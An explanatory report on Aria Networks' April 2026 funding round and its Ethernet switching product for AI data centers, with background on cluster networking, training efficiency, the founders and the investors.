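# Aria Networks and its $125 million funding round for AI data-center networking

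## What did Aria Networks announce, and what does a network do in an AI data center?

Aria Networks is a company in Palo Alto, California, that makes switches and software for the networks inside AI data centers. On 7 April 2026 it disclosed $125 million in funding from four investment firms and put its product, Deep Networking, on general sale. The product combines Ethernet switches, software that measures and adjusts the network, and engineers who work inside the customer's team. Babu reported for Reuters that Aria designed the network to work with any AI chip on the market, including Nvidia's and Google's, so that a customer could change chips without overhauling the network. Aria described this more vaguely, saying that the product lets operators be "accelerator agnostic".

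An accelerator is a chip that does the heavy calculation of AI, such as a GPU from Nvidia or AMD or a TPU from Google. Large models need many accelerators at once, partly for memory and partly for speed. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many Nvidia H100s are needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 just to hold the finished model. Training takes at least 102, because it requires storing several extra numbers for every parameter. Finishing the training in 60 days takes about 18,500. Meta reported using more than 16,000 to train the model.

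An AI cluster is a set of accelerators that work together on one job. Each holds a piece of the model or handles a share of the training text, and soon needs results from the others to continue. In one common arrangement, each group of accelerators processes different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups combine their results before any of them starts the next step. This exchange happens every few seconds or more often, and may move gigabytes of data each time.

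### From one accelerator to another

Suppose an accelerator has just finished such a calculation, and another one at the far end of the hall needs the result. The data starts in the first accelerator's memory and passes first through a network interface card, or NIC. Most AI servers have one NIC for each accelerator, often attached directly to it, according to the *AI Network Solution Guide* from Arista, an established switch maker and a rival of Aria. The NIC fetches the data, cuts it into packets and labels each packet with its destination address.

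The packets leave the NIC as electrical signals. Light in a glass fiber carries data better over distances of more than a few meters, so a plug-in part called a transceiver turns the signals into light, and a second transceiver at the other end of the fiber turns the light back into electrical signals. In a slide presentation, Arista (2026) counted 257,904 links and 515,808 transceivers for a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs, in just the network that joins the GPUs to one another.

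The fiber leads to a switch, a box with dozens of ports and a specialized chip inside. The chip reads the address on each packet and forwards the packet through a port that leads toward its destination. If other packets are queuing for that port, the new one waits in a small memory called a buffer. In a large cluster, the first switch usually has no direct cable to the destination, so the packet goes up to a second switch and down to a third. This path includes three switches, four cables and up to eight transceivers. The receiving NIC then writes the data into the second accelerator's memory and signals that the transfer is complete.

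### Scale-up, scale-out and front-end networks

Inside a server or a rack, a scale-up network links accelerators directly or through a single layer of special switches, without passing data through the NICs. The largest common example is Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives its speed as up to 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU. That figure counts both directions, so a GPU can send about 900 gigabytes per second, compared with about 100 for a fast NIC.

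This tenfold gap is typical and explains why clusters have two networks. Scale-up links are very fast but do not reach far. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) traces the growth of Nvidia's scale-up groups from 8 GPUs to 72, with plans for 1,152. Huawei already joins 384 accelerators this way. Even the planned size is far below the 16,000 or more GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B.

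The scale-out, or back-end, network connects racks to each other. Data crosses it along the path described above, through NICs, transceivers, fiber and switches. Many transfers share its links, so the speed between two accelerators depends on where they are and what other traffic is moving at the time.

A third network, the front-end, connects the servers to storage, ordinary computers and the outside world, including the model's users. It usually has its own NICs, attached to each server's main processors rather than to the accelerators. Arista adds a fourth category, scale-across, for links between clusters in different buildings.

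Training a large model requires a scale-out network. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, often doesn't, because it fits on a single accelerator or inside one scale-up group. But models and their inputs have grown, and some operators now process the question on one set of machines and generate the answer on another. The intermediate data has to travel between them, so scale-out networks have become more common in clusters that do only inference.

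Aria started with scale-out. Network World's *Apstra founder launches Aria to tackle AI networking performance* (2025) described its target in November 2025 as the back-end Ethernet network that connects GPUs. Ten weeks later, the company was pitching its designs for scale-out, scale-up, scale-across and front-end networks, according to Converge Digest's *Aria Networks Emerges from Stealth with 1.6TbE Tomahawk 6 AI Switches* (2026). Mansour Karam, Aria's chief executive, later added storage networks in an interview, Pulse 2.0's *Aria Networks*, and said that the company had "expanded the scope" to all of these. But he also listed the same five networks under future goals and did not say which of them customers already run on Aria's equipment, so scale-out is the safest assumption.

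### Ethernet, InfiniBand and RoCE

Ethernet is the standard that most offices and data centers use to move packets between machines. Many companies make Ethernet equipment, and a switch from one usually works with a NIC from another. Ethernet was not designed for AI, however. In its basic form, a switch drops packets when its buffer is full, and the sender has to detect the loss and resend them. The delay hardly matters for a web page, but it matters a great deal in a cluster where thousands of accelerators wait for the last packet.

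InfiniBand is a rival standard from around 2000 that became popular in supercomputers. It needs its own switches and NICs. A device on an InfiniBand network sends a packet only when the next device has room for it, so full buffers don't cause packet loss. Nvidia has been the main supplier since it bought the InfiniBand specialist Mellanox in 2020.

InfiniBand was also built around remote direct memory access, or RDMA. In ordinary networking, a server's operating system copies outgoing data into its own memory before the NIC can send it, and the receiving server does the same in reverse. This copying is too slow for AI. With RDMA, the sending server's NIC reads data directly from that server's memory, and the receiving server's NIC writes it directly into the other's, without involving either server's main processor.

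RoCE, short for RDMA over Converged Ethernet, brings this shortcut to Ethernet. It performs poorly when packets are lost, so operators usually set up the Ethernet network to avoid losing any, using two mechanisms. With the first, a switch marks packets when a queue starts to build, and the sender slows down in response. If that comes too late and a buffer is nearly full, the second lets a device make the neighboring device briefly stop sending. Both mechanisms have to be configured, and much of what Aria sells is software that does this.

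Both standards are used in large clusters. Sklba (2026), in *Cisco Data Center Networking*, lists RoCE and InfiniBand as the options for training large models on more than 1,000 GPUs. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, call RoCE the dominant transport in Ethernet AI clusters, and *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) calls it the dominant open standard in AI clusters generally. Both papers present ways to overcome RoCE's weaknesses, so neither team has an obvious motive to exaggerate its success.

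Aria's switches use Ethernet, support RoCE, and come in two speeds, 800G and 1.6T. According to SiliconANGLE's *Data center switch maker Aria Networks raises $125M* (2026), an 800G port handles 800 gigabits per second and a 1.6T port handles twice that, 1.6 terabits per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so an 800G port carries 100 gigabytes per second. One gigabyte of data therefore takes ten milliseconds to pass through an 800G port and five through a 1.6T port, if nothing delays it.

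The doubling comes from the circuits at the edge of the switch chip, each of which combines many slow streams of data into one fast stream and drives one lane. An 800G port can combine eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second, and a 1.6T port combines eight lanes of 200. An accelerator cannot use the higher speed unless its NIC is equally fast, and the fastest NICs in Arista's September 2026 list of common models run at 800G. For now, 1.6T ports are mostly useful for connecting switches to each other or for splitting between two NICs.

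### Why the number of ports matters

No single switch has enough ports for a cluster of thousands of accelerators, so operators usually arrange switches in two tiers. The lower switches, called leaves, connect to the accelerators' NICs. The upper switches, called spines, connect only to leaves. Every leaf has a cable to every spine, so a packet can travel between any two leaves through any spine.

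The maximum size follows from the number of ports on each switch, k. To let every accelerator send at full speed at once, a leaf needs as much capacity going up as coming in from below. So it uses half its ports, k/2, for accelerators and the other half for spines. That fixes the number of spines at k/2. Each spine has k ports, one per leaf, so there can be k leaves. With k leaves and k/2 accelerators on each, the network connects

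k × k/2 = k²/2 endpoints.

An endpoint here is one NIC port, which in the simplest design corresponds to one accelerator. The formula gives 2,048 endpoints with 64 ports per switch and 8,192 with 128. Operators can connect more endpoints by oversubscribing the network, which means giving the leaves fewer upward links than downward ones, but then the accelerators cannot all send at full speed at once. Arista reports that scale-out networks for AI are almost never oversubscribed.

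Doubling the ports on each switch therefore quadruples the number of accelerators the network can connect. It also reduces the number of switches needed per accelerator. The 64-port network needs 96 switches for 2,048 endpoints, or about one for every 21. The 128-port network needs 192 switches for 8,192 endpoints, or about one for every 43.

A third tier of switches raises the limit to k³/4, which is 65,536 endpoints for 64-port switches. But a three-tier network needs five switches for every three in a two-tier network with the same number of endpoints, and its longest path crosses five switches instead of three. Arista advises against three-tier designs for scale-out networks, though it also sells very large switches that make a third tier less necessary.

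An operator can also get more ports by making each one slower, because a switch chip has a fixed number of lanes and the operator can divide them up differently. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* gives the example of Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, which Aria uses. The chip's 512 lanes of 100 gigabits per second can serve as 64 ports at 800G, 128 at 400G or 256 at 200G. Its successor, the Tomahawk 6, has twice the capacity, so it offers each port count at twice the speed.

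| Ports per switch | Leaves | Spines | Endpoints | Port speed, 51.2 Tb/s chip | Port speed, 102.4 Tb/s chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 32 | 2,048 | 800G | 1.6T |
| 128 | 128 | 64 | 8,192 | 400G | 800G |
| 256 | 256 | 128 | 32,768 | 200G | 400G |
| 512 | 512 | 256 | 131,072 | 100G | 200G |

The table helps check Aria's claim, reported by Converge Digest in February 2026, that its switches could support clusters of more than 32,000 accelerators in two tiers. The formula gives a limit of 32,768 accelerators for switches with 256 ports, but a 102.4-terabit switch has 256 ports only when each runs at 400G. At 800G, the limit is 8,192. The claim therefore holds if each accelerator gets only 400G, or if the customer builds two separate networks and connects every NIC to both.

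*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes networks of the second type, which OpenAI and Microsoft use to train their largest models. One example is a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with an 800G NIC. Three tiers of 64-port switches could connect only 65,536 GPUs. The design instead splits each NIC into eight 100G connections and builds eight parallel two-tier networks from the same switches, which have 512 ports each at that speed. This has room for 131,072 GPUs, and for the same capacity it needs two-thirds of the transceivers and three-fifths of the switches of a three-tier network. It also makes the NIC's job harder, because the NIC has to spread its traffic evenly over eight networks, and the team developed a new protocol to do that.

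All these figures are for capacity. A network with enough capacity can still become congested, because several large transfers may end up on the same link while neighboring links are idle.

### Model FLOPs utilization and token efficiency

Aria asks customers to judge the network by how much work the accelerators get done, rather than by speeds and port counts, which describe only the network itself. It uses two measures for this.

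The first is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* defines MFU as the operations that a model requires, divided by the operations that the hardware could have performed in the same time at its theoretical peak:

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ peak operations per second

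A token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word. By a standard approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 405 billion parameters needs 2.43 trillion operations per token. Nvidia's B200 accelerator has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second at the precision common in training, so it could process at most about 926 tokens per second. If each B200 in a cluster actually processes 370 tokens per second, the cluster's MFU is 370/926, or 40%.

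That number is realistic. In Network World's *Aria Networks raises $125M and debuts its approach for AI-optimized networks* (2026), Karam said MFU is typically 33% to 45% for training and often below 30% for inference. Xu and colleagues' estimate of 18,500 H100s also implies an MFU of about 40%, given the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta reported for the training. At 50%, about 14,800 H100s would have been enough.

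The network explains at most part of the missing 60%. Accelerators also lose time when they wait for their own memory, when the software leaves gaps between calculations, and when there are too few requests to fill the chip. MFU combines all these losses in one figure. It is a particularly poor guide to inference, because the accelerator spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory when a model writes an answer, so its MFU is low even if everything works perfectly. SemiAnalysis considers the share of memory bandwidth in use often a better measure for inference. Karam's figure of less than 30% for inference is therefore weak evidence of a network problem.

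The second measure is token efficiency, which Aria calls "the defining metric of the AI factory era". Network World reports that Aria uses the term to mean either tokens per dollar or tokens per unit of time. Reuters gave only the first meaning, describing it as a data center's output relative to its running costs.

Tokens per dollar has an established definition. SemiAnalysis divides the tokens a chip produces in an hour by the chip's full hourly cost, including its share of the infrastructure. (The firm has some connection to Aria, since its founder, Dylan Patel, praised the company in the April press release.) For example, an accelerator that produces 2,000 tokens per second, or 7.2 million per hour, at a cost of $3 per hour produces 2.4 million tokens per dollar.

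If a better network raises output by 5% but also raises the hourly cost by 5%, to $3.15, tokens per second go up while tokens per dollar stay at 2.4 million. A claim that a network improves token efficiency by some percentage therefore means little unless the seller specifies tokens per second or tokens per dollar. Even then, as SemiAnalysis points out, a fair comparison needs the same model, workload and way of counting costs.

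## Who founded Aria, and who put in the $125 million?

Mansour Karam, the chief executive, and Subhachandra Chandra, the chief technology officer, founded Aria in January 2025. Karam studied computer and communications engineering at the American University of Beirut, then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford. The outline of his career comes mostly from his own account in Pulse 2.0.

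Karam began at RouteScience, whose products compared routes across the internet and picked the one that performed best. He was its principal architect and stayed through its sale to Avaya, a maker of business telephone systems. In 2006 he joined Arista, now a rival of Aria, as its first business leader and worked with early customers to decide what its first products should do. He then moved to Big Switch Networks during the first wave of software-defined networking, which shifts decisions about traffic from individual switches to central software.

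In an admiring profile, *He Already Built Two Networking Revolutions*, YesPress reports that Karam was at Arista for eight years, until the company went public in 2014. That can't be right, because YesPress also reports that he was at Big Switch before he founded his next company, Apstra, in 2014. The profile's other details may also be unreliable.

### Apstra and intent-based networking

Karam's co-founders at Apstra included David Cheriton, a Stanford professor who had also co-founded Arista, and Sasha Ratkovic, who had run data center automation at Juniper Networks, another switch maker. CRN's *Upstart Aria Networks Unveils AI‑Native Networking Platform For The AI Factory Era* describes Karam as Apstra's founder and chief executive before its sale, but he can only have been chief executive in the earlier years. Converge Digest's *Juniper to acquire Apstra for Intent-Based networking and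 assurance* (2020) gives his title in late 2019 as president, and Cheriton was chief executive when Juniper agreed to buy the company.

Apstra sold software for running data center networks. Engineers traditionally wrote the settings for each switch by hand, and one wrong line could cut off part of the network. In intent-based networking, the operator describes the network they want, and the software works out the settings and keeps checking that the network matches the description.

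In the previous section's two-tier network of 64 leaves and 32 spines, for example, the operator states that every leaf must link to every spine. The software writes the settings for all 96 switches and installs them. It also derives a list of the 2,048 links that the switches should report, with each leaf connected to 32 spines, each on a particular port. It then compares this list with the telemetry, the measurements that the switches report about themselves. If a technician has plugged a cable into the wrong port, a leaf reports the wrong neighbor and the software alerts the operator. Data Center Knowledge's *Juniper Acquires Data Center Intent-Based Networking Startup Apstra* (2020) lists the same steps: configure, deploy, monitor and validate.

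Apstra's software worked with switches from several makers, including Juniper, and with SONiC, the open-source operating system that Aria now uses. Aria has kept other parts of Apstra's approach too. It promises "intent-based configuration" in its April release and, like Apstra, tells customers they won't be tied to a single supplier.

But Apstra's method was limited because "everything was rule based," as Karam told Network World in November 2025. A rule can check whether a link is up and leads to the right switch. It is much harder to write rules that judge whether a correctly wired network is performing as well as it could for its current job, because the right answer changes with the traffic. Karam thinks AI can handle this second problem, and he compares the change to self-driving systems' move away from hard-coded rules.

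### The sale to Juniper

Published dates for the sale range from 2019 to 2021. Juniper Networks announced the agreement on 7 December 2020 and reported completing the purchase on 27 January 2021 (Juniper Networks, 2021). Network World gives the year of the agreement, while Karam and CRN give the year of completion. The 2019 date in Converge Digest's February 2026 article is a mistake.

Juniper did not give a price when it announced the deal. According to RCR Wireless' *Juniper to acquire intent-based networking company Apstra*, Juniper expected the deal to have no material effect on its 2021 results and to contribute to growth in 2022. Juniper had revenue of more than $4 billion a year, so Apstra's sales must have been small by comparison. The sale is evidence that Karam can build a product that a large supplier wants to own, but much weaker evidence that he can build a large business, which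 Aria's investors need.

### From Juniper to a shipping product

Karam went to Juniper with Apstra and led the data center products organization there. He told CRN that he again worked on hardware and software together at Juniper, and saw an "explosion of new demand" from customers because of AI. He concluded that he needed to start a company from scratch. He told Network World that data center networking had grown by single-digit percentages a year for a decade or two. When a market like that suddenly grows much faster, existing suppliers leave some customers underserved, which gives a newcomer an opening.

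YesPress says Chandra worked at Arista before Aria but doesn't give dates or a job title. Karam says the rest of the team came from Arista, Juniper, Apstra, Cisco, Meta, Google, the storage company Pure Storage and the self-driving start-up Ghost.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Karam and Chandra found Aria | Network World |
| November 2025 | Aria demonstrates its switches in SCinet, the temporary network built for the SC25 supercomputing conference | Pulse 2.0 |
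| 19 January to 18 February 2026 | A customer places the first purchase order | Calculated from Karam's figures |
| 2 February 2026 | Aria announces its first products and plans the first 1.6T shipments for the same month | Converge Digest |
| 7 April 2026 | Aria puts Deep Networking on general sale and discloses the $125 million | Aria Networks |

Karam says the first order came 383 days after the company was formed. If Aria was formed in January 2025, the order came between 19 January and 18 February 2026. YesPress says Karam had left Juniper and co-founded Aria by October 2024, which would put the first order in the autumn of 2025. But Karam also says general sale came about 15 months after founding, which fits January 2025. A start in October 2024 would make it about 18 months.

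When Aria wrote in April that it had "customer orders in hand", the oldest order was therefore between seven and eleven weeks old. Karam says customers had also started using the platform in production within the same 15 months, so any production experience was equally short.

Fifteen months is still quick for a company that sells switches. Aria managed it partly because it buys its switch chips from Broadcom and builds on SONiC, an existing operating system, instead of designing a chip or writing an operating system from scratch. Its rivals can do the same, so the speed is better evidence of the team's ability than of how hard the product would be to copy.

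### The investors and the board

Aria's earliest known backer is Sutter Hill Ventures, a Silicon Valley firm that often helps create the companies it funds. A partner typically starts working with one or two engineers before they have a product. The firm provides the first money and sometimes office space, helps recruit the team, and may lend the company a temporary chief executive. Mike Speiser, a Sutter Hill partner, was the first chief executive of the data company Snowflake. Pure Storage, one of the companies Aria hired from, started in Sutter Hill's offices in 2009.

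Aria may have started in a similar way, but the evidence is thin. The April release calls Stefan Dyckerhoff of Sutter Hill a "Founding Investor" and says the three other firms "join" Sutter Hill, so Sutter Hill was involved before them, probably from the beginning. Neither the release nor Karam's interviews mention Sutter Hill helping to form the company. Karam had already founded one company and knew many engineers in the field, so he needed less of this help than a first-time founder would.

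The three firms that joined are:

- Atreides Management, which invests in both listed and private technology companies. Gavin Baker, a former Fidelity fund manager, founded it and is its chief investment officer.
- Valor Equity Partners, an early investor in Tesla and SpaceX.
- Eclipse Ventures, which concentrates on companies that make physical products. It may not be betting on Aria alone: Narcisi (2026), in *The 10 Hottest Networking Startups Of 2026*, lists "Eclipse Capital", probably the same firm, among the backers of Eridu, another AI networking start-up.

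Baker joined the board in April. The other directors are Dyckerhoff, Karam and Chandra, so founders and investors have two seats each. Valor and Eclipse have none. Both investor-directors, whose firms own part of the company, praised the product in the release. Dyckerhoff cited the technology, the momentum and, "above all, the founders", a common reason to invest in a company with hardly any sales history.

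Aria has said little about how it will spend the money. Babu reported only that it would go toward building "Networks that Think", the company's slogan for its product. Karam told Network World that the software's intelligence and range of functions were a big area of continued investment. Neither he nor the release gave a budget for engineers, equipment or sales.

### One round or several?

Start-ups usually raise a small seed round first, then larger rounds called Series A, Series B and so on, generally named after the class of shares that investors receive. Babu called the $125 million Aria's first series funding round and a Series A. SiliconANGLE reported that Aria had closed a single round of that size. Network World called it "total funding", which would include anything raised earlier. Aria's release gives the sum and the four names but doesn't label the round. Some aggregators list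 a Series B, but neither the release nor the news reports of the time support that label.

US companies that sell shares privately usually have to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission on a Form D within 15 days of the first sale. According to Innolope's *Aria Networks, Inc. raised $73.0M*, a third-party summary, Aria filed one on 21 April 2026 and reported an offering of $99,999,927, of which it had sold $72,999,939.

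The larger figure is almost exactly $25 million short of $125 million. The simplest explanation is that Sutter Hill, perhaps with others, had invested about $25 million earlier, and that Aria then offered another $100 million in a Series A. This would fit Network World's phrase "total funding", the statement that three firms "join" an existing investor, and Reuters' label. It would conflict only with the description of a single $125 million round.

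On this reading, about $27 million of the new shares were still unsold two weeks after the announcement, and Aria had received roughly $98 million. Investors may have promised the rest for later, since they sometimes pay in installments. The timing also supports this reading, because if Aria filed on time, it made the first sale no earlier than 6 April, one day before it announced the full sum.

This is an inference from round numbers. Aria may instead have raised $52 million earlier, which would also make $125 million when added to the $73 million sold. In that case, it already had all the money it announced and was looking for up to $27 million more. An earlier Form D, if Aria filed one, could show which explanation is correct.

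The lead investor, which negotiates the price and usually contributes the most, is also uncertain. Startup Intros' *Aria Networks raised $125M in a Series A round* (2026) names Sutter Hill, but Startup Intros is an aggregator, and the release names no lead. If there were two stages, Atreides is at least as plausible a lead for the second, because a new lead investor commonly receives a board seat and Baker was the only new director.

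Aria has not published a valuation or said how much each firm invested. Form D has no field for either, and Startup Intros leaves its valuation field blank. The valuation can't be calculated from the sum raised without knowing what share of the company investors received. For example, a $100 million investment would value the company at $500 million if investors received 20% of it, or $1 billion if they received 10%.

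There is no sign of a later round. Narcisi's article of 4 December 2026 gives funding figures for several of the start-ups it lists, but none for Aria. However, her entry on Aria mostly repeats CRN's April coverage, so it might not reflect a new, unannounced investment.

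## Why do AI chips lose time waiting for the network?

Accelerators lose time to the network when they finish one calculation and cannot start the next until data arrives from elsewhere. In training, this can happen at every step, when the accelerators average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce. A gradient is a list of numbers giving the change to each parameter, which each accelerator calculates from its own share of the text. Every accelerator needs the average so that all copies of the model stay identical.

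### How an all-reduce works

Software for exchanging gradients, such as Nvidia's NCCL, often connects accelerators in a ring, where each one receives data from one neighbor and sends data to another. If a single accelerator instead collected all the gradients, averaged them and sent back the result, its link would have to carry the data for all the others.

With four accelerators, each one divides its gradient into four pieces. First, each passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to that piece and passes the sum on. After three such steps, every accelerator holds one piece with contributions from all four. Three more steps carry the finished pieces around the ring. With N accelerators, there are 2(N − 1) steps, and each accelerator sends 1/N of the data in every step, so

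time ≈ 2(N − 1)/N × data ÷ link speed.

The fraction is close to 2 for any large N, so ten gigabytes takes about 0.2 seconds over 800 Gb/s links (100 gigabytes per second), whether the ring has 100 members or 10,000.

Suppose one link runs at half speed. Every link in the ring carries almost twice the full 10 gigabytes, so the slow one takes 0.4 seconds and the accelerators wait for it. If they calculate for 2 seconds and only then exchange their gradients, each training step grows from 2.2 to 2.4 seconds, and throughput falls by about 8%. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, one slow link would reduce output as much as switching off about 830 of them.

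Khashab and colleagues report that in Nvidia's measurements, the healthy accelerators alternate between sending at full speed and sending nothing, because the exchange consists of many small messages that each depend on earlier ones.

The formula leaves out latency, the fixed delay that each step adds however little data it carries. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) studied its effect in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, using recordings of real jobs from a Swiss supercomputer and a Microsoft cluster. They kept the calculations and the order of messages as recorded, and worked out how long the same job would take on a different network. For xAI's Grok-1, raising the latency from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond lengthened the run by less than 0.3% on 16 GPUs, but from about 11 seconds to 31 on 4,096 GPUs. A healthy network inside one building adds far less than a millisecond,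 normally 1 to 50 microseconds, and latency in that range made almost no difference to the training jobs.

### Hiding the exchange behind calculation

Training software can avoid much of this waiting. The accelerators calculate a model's gradient one layer at a time, from the last layer to the first, so they can start exchanging the last layer's numbers while they work on the layer before it.

Suppose the model in the example has 50 equal layers. Only the final exchange, for the first layer, has no calculation left to overlap with. It takes 0.004 seconds on healthy links and 0.008 if one link runs at half speed. The slow link therefore lengthens the whole step from 2.004 to 2.008 seconds, a loss of 0.2%, compared with 8% without overlap.

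Engineers call the communication time that they can't hide behind computation "exposed communication." Computation may hide all of the delay from a small network fault, but only part of the delay from a large one. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) shows this in a simulation of Llama 3.1 70B training on 96 GPUs, with six ways of dividing up the work and a fault on one link at a time. When the link lost 25% of its bandwidth, the average slowdown was at most 1.8%. When it lost 75%, the average reached 34.8% in the worst arrangement. A completely dead link slowed training by no more than 9.1%, because the simulated network rerouted traffic around dead links but kept using slow ones. Monitoring that checks only whether links are up would therefore miss slow links, which can delay training more than dead ones.

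Gradients are also the easiest traffic to hide. Operators often use tensor parallelism, which splits a single layer across several accelerators that must combine their results before any can start the next layer. In tests with GPT models, *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found that combining these results took 10% to 45% of each step, while exchanging gradients had minimal impact. But operators usually keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up group, where a scale-out switch can't help.

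Traffic from mixture-of-experts models leaves the rack more often. Many of these models' layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. The experts sit on different accelerators, so every accelerator sends tokens to many others in one exchange and gets the results back in a second. Each exchange is called an all-to-all. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, each with two exchanges, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). That paper, *DisagMoE* (2026) and *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) all measured how much time the exchanges take.

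| Source | Model and hardware | Share of training time in expert traffic |
|---|---|---|
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | DeepSeek-V3, experts within one GB200 NVL72 rack | About 20% |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | DeepSeek-V3, experts spread over H100 servers | 40–60% |
| *DisagMoE* | DeepSeek-MoE, one server | 22% |
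| *DisagMoE* | DeepSeek-MoE, eight servers | Nearly 78% |
| *HyperParallel-FSDP* | 505-billion-parameter model on 384 Huawei Ascend cards | 19.5%, exposed communication only |

The first four figures describe training before the improvements those papers propose, so they are closer to a bad case than to a typical one. Still, they all show that the time lost to the network rises steeply when experts no longer fit in one scale-up group, which is where a faster scale-out network can help most.

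Not every mixture-of-experts model needs a fast network. Bonato and colleagues found that bandwidth had almost no effect on training speed for Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model, on 4,096 GPUs, because calculation took up most of the time. One likely reason is that Grok-1 has only 8 experts per layer, against 256 in DeepSeek-V3. For Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, by contrast, going from 100 to 200 Gb/s roughly halved the time per step, and further increases helped up to about 800 Gb/s but made little difference beyond that. These results are best cases, since the method assumes a network without congestion or faults.

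### Collisions and converging traffic

A two-tier network has many paths between two leaves, but RoCE normally keeps each transfer on a single path so that its packets arrive in order. The leaf switch picks the path by applying a formula to the addresses in the packet. The choice is effectively random and doesn't take into account how busy each path is.

Assigning transfers to links at random works well for thousands of small transfers, because the load evens out. AI clusters have a few enormous transfers that start at the same moment. If 32 accelerators on one leaf switch each start a transfer and the switch assigns them at random to 32 upward links, about 12 links will stay empty on average. The busiest link will usually carry three or four transfers, each at a third or a quarter of full speed.

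Araujo and colleagues measured the effect on 64 GPUs with 400 Gb/s NICs. In a ring all-reduce with large messages, ordinary RoCE generally reached only half of the possible throughput. Splitting each transfer over several connections helped, but using more than eight added little. The team was promoting its own protocol, MRC, which spreads each transfer's packets over hundreds of paths. But it ran both protocols on the same GPUs, NICs and switches, and used a configuration that suits RoCE when testing it.

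*LLMPrism* (2025) describes a production cluster where something similar may have happened. Traffic between groups of accelerators normally averaged 100 to 180 Gb/s at each switch. During one hour, it fell to about 30 to 60 Gb/s at some switches, and the engineers received an alert to check for congestion.

Other customers' jobs can also cause delays. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* ran training jobs alongside others on the same machines. Inside one server of A100 GPUs, the slowdown was generally below 10% to 15%, with some extreme outliers. It was negligible in a GB300 NVL72 rack but much more severe on large supercomputers, where jobs share a network of many switches.

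Better use of the available paths solves collisions, but it can't help with incast, when many senders transmit to the same accelerator at once. If seven accelerators each send at 400 Gb/s to a NIC that can receive only 400 Gb/s, they get at most a seventh of their speed, whichever paths they use.

Incast can also slow traffic headed elsewhere. When the switch's buffer fills, RoCE's safety mechanism signals the neighboring switch to stop sending, and that switch holds back packets for other destinations too. Araujo and colleagues tested this with seven senders, one receiver and an unrelated transfer to an idle server in the same rack. The unrelated transfer slowed by about 25%, even with congestion control switched on. When each transfer used eight connections, the average loss was smaller, but in some one-second intervals the speed dropped by 75%. The right congestion settings are hard to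 choose because they depend on the traffic pattern.

### Failing transceivers and links

Dirt on a fiber end, heat or an aging laser weakens the light that reaches a transceiver, so the receiver misreads some bits. It can correct a few errors, but if there are too many, it discards the packet and the sender has to transmit it again.

RoCE performs badly when packets are lost. Araujo and colleagues made every NIC in their 64-GPU cluster drop packets at random, and RoCE was practically unusable for all-reduce at 1% loss and performed badly even at 0.1%. In a large all-to-all, 0.1% loss was barely noticeable because each accelerator had many transfers in progress, and the others continued while one recovered. The test exaggerates the loss rate of a normal cluster, where a single dirty connector would affect only one link, but one bad link is enough to slow a whole ring.

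A failing transceiver can also make a link flap, or repeatedly go down and come back. This happened during a production job on 50,000 GPUs at OpenAI, when one transceiver on a leaf switch interrupted four links, three of which led to servers in the job. The cluster had about 200,000 links between NICs and leaf switches, yet throughput fell by about 25% for a minute, a loss of about 210 GPU-hours of work.

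Such a failure used to do more damage. Each NIC in that cluster has four connections to different leaves and can continue on three. In a simpler design, a NIC has only one connection, and losing it would crash the job, as OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, which Arista says may be tens of minutes old. If 16,000 accelerators have to repeat 20 minutes of work, they lose about 5,300 accelerator-hours, 25 times as much as in the transceiver incident.

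Links between leaves and spines matter less, because traffic can take other routes. A conventional network can take seconds or even tens of seconds to find them, according to OpenAI. With MRC, switching routes takes microseconds. OpenAI saw several of these links flap every minute during training without a measurable effect on the job. When a whole spine switch stopped forwarding packets during a job on 75,000 GPUs, about a quarter of the connections lost packets. Throughput dipped, then recovered before anyone restarted the switch.

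Crashes were a serious problem for the previous generation of large jobs. According to *Mycroft* (2025), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. In its own 2024 report, Meta attributed 35 of them, about 8%, to switches and cables, and more than half to the GPUs and their memory. It also reported model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 38% to 43%, which covers only the time a job is running and so excludes the time lost to crashes.

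### One bad NIC among 10,000 accelerators

Karam told Network World that a single bad NIC in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators can lower MFU by 1.7% during an all-reduce. The article doesn't specify how slow the NIC was or whether Aria measured or calculated the figure. It is also unclear whether the 1.7% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If MFU starts at 40%, the first would leave it at 39.3% and the second at 38.3%, which means about 4% less output.

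Both readings are plausible. In the example with 2 seconds of calculation and 0.2 seconds of exchange, the step would have to grow by about 0.04 seconds on the first reading and about 0.1 seconds on the second. A NIC at half speed adds 0.2 seconds to the exchange, so the claim is correct if the software hides about 80% of that extra time on the first reading, or about half on the second. With the nearly perfect overlap of the 50-layer example, the claim would be too high.

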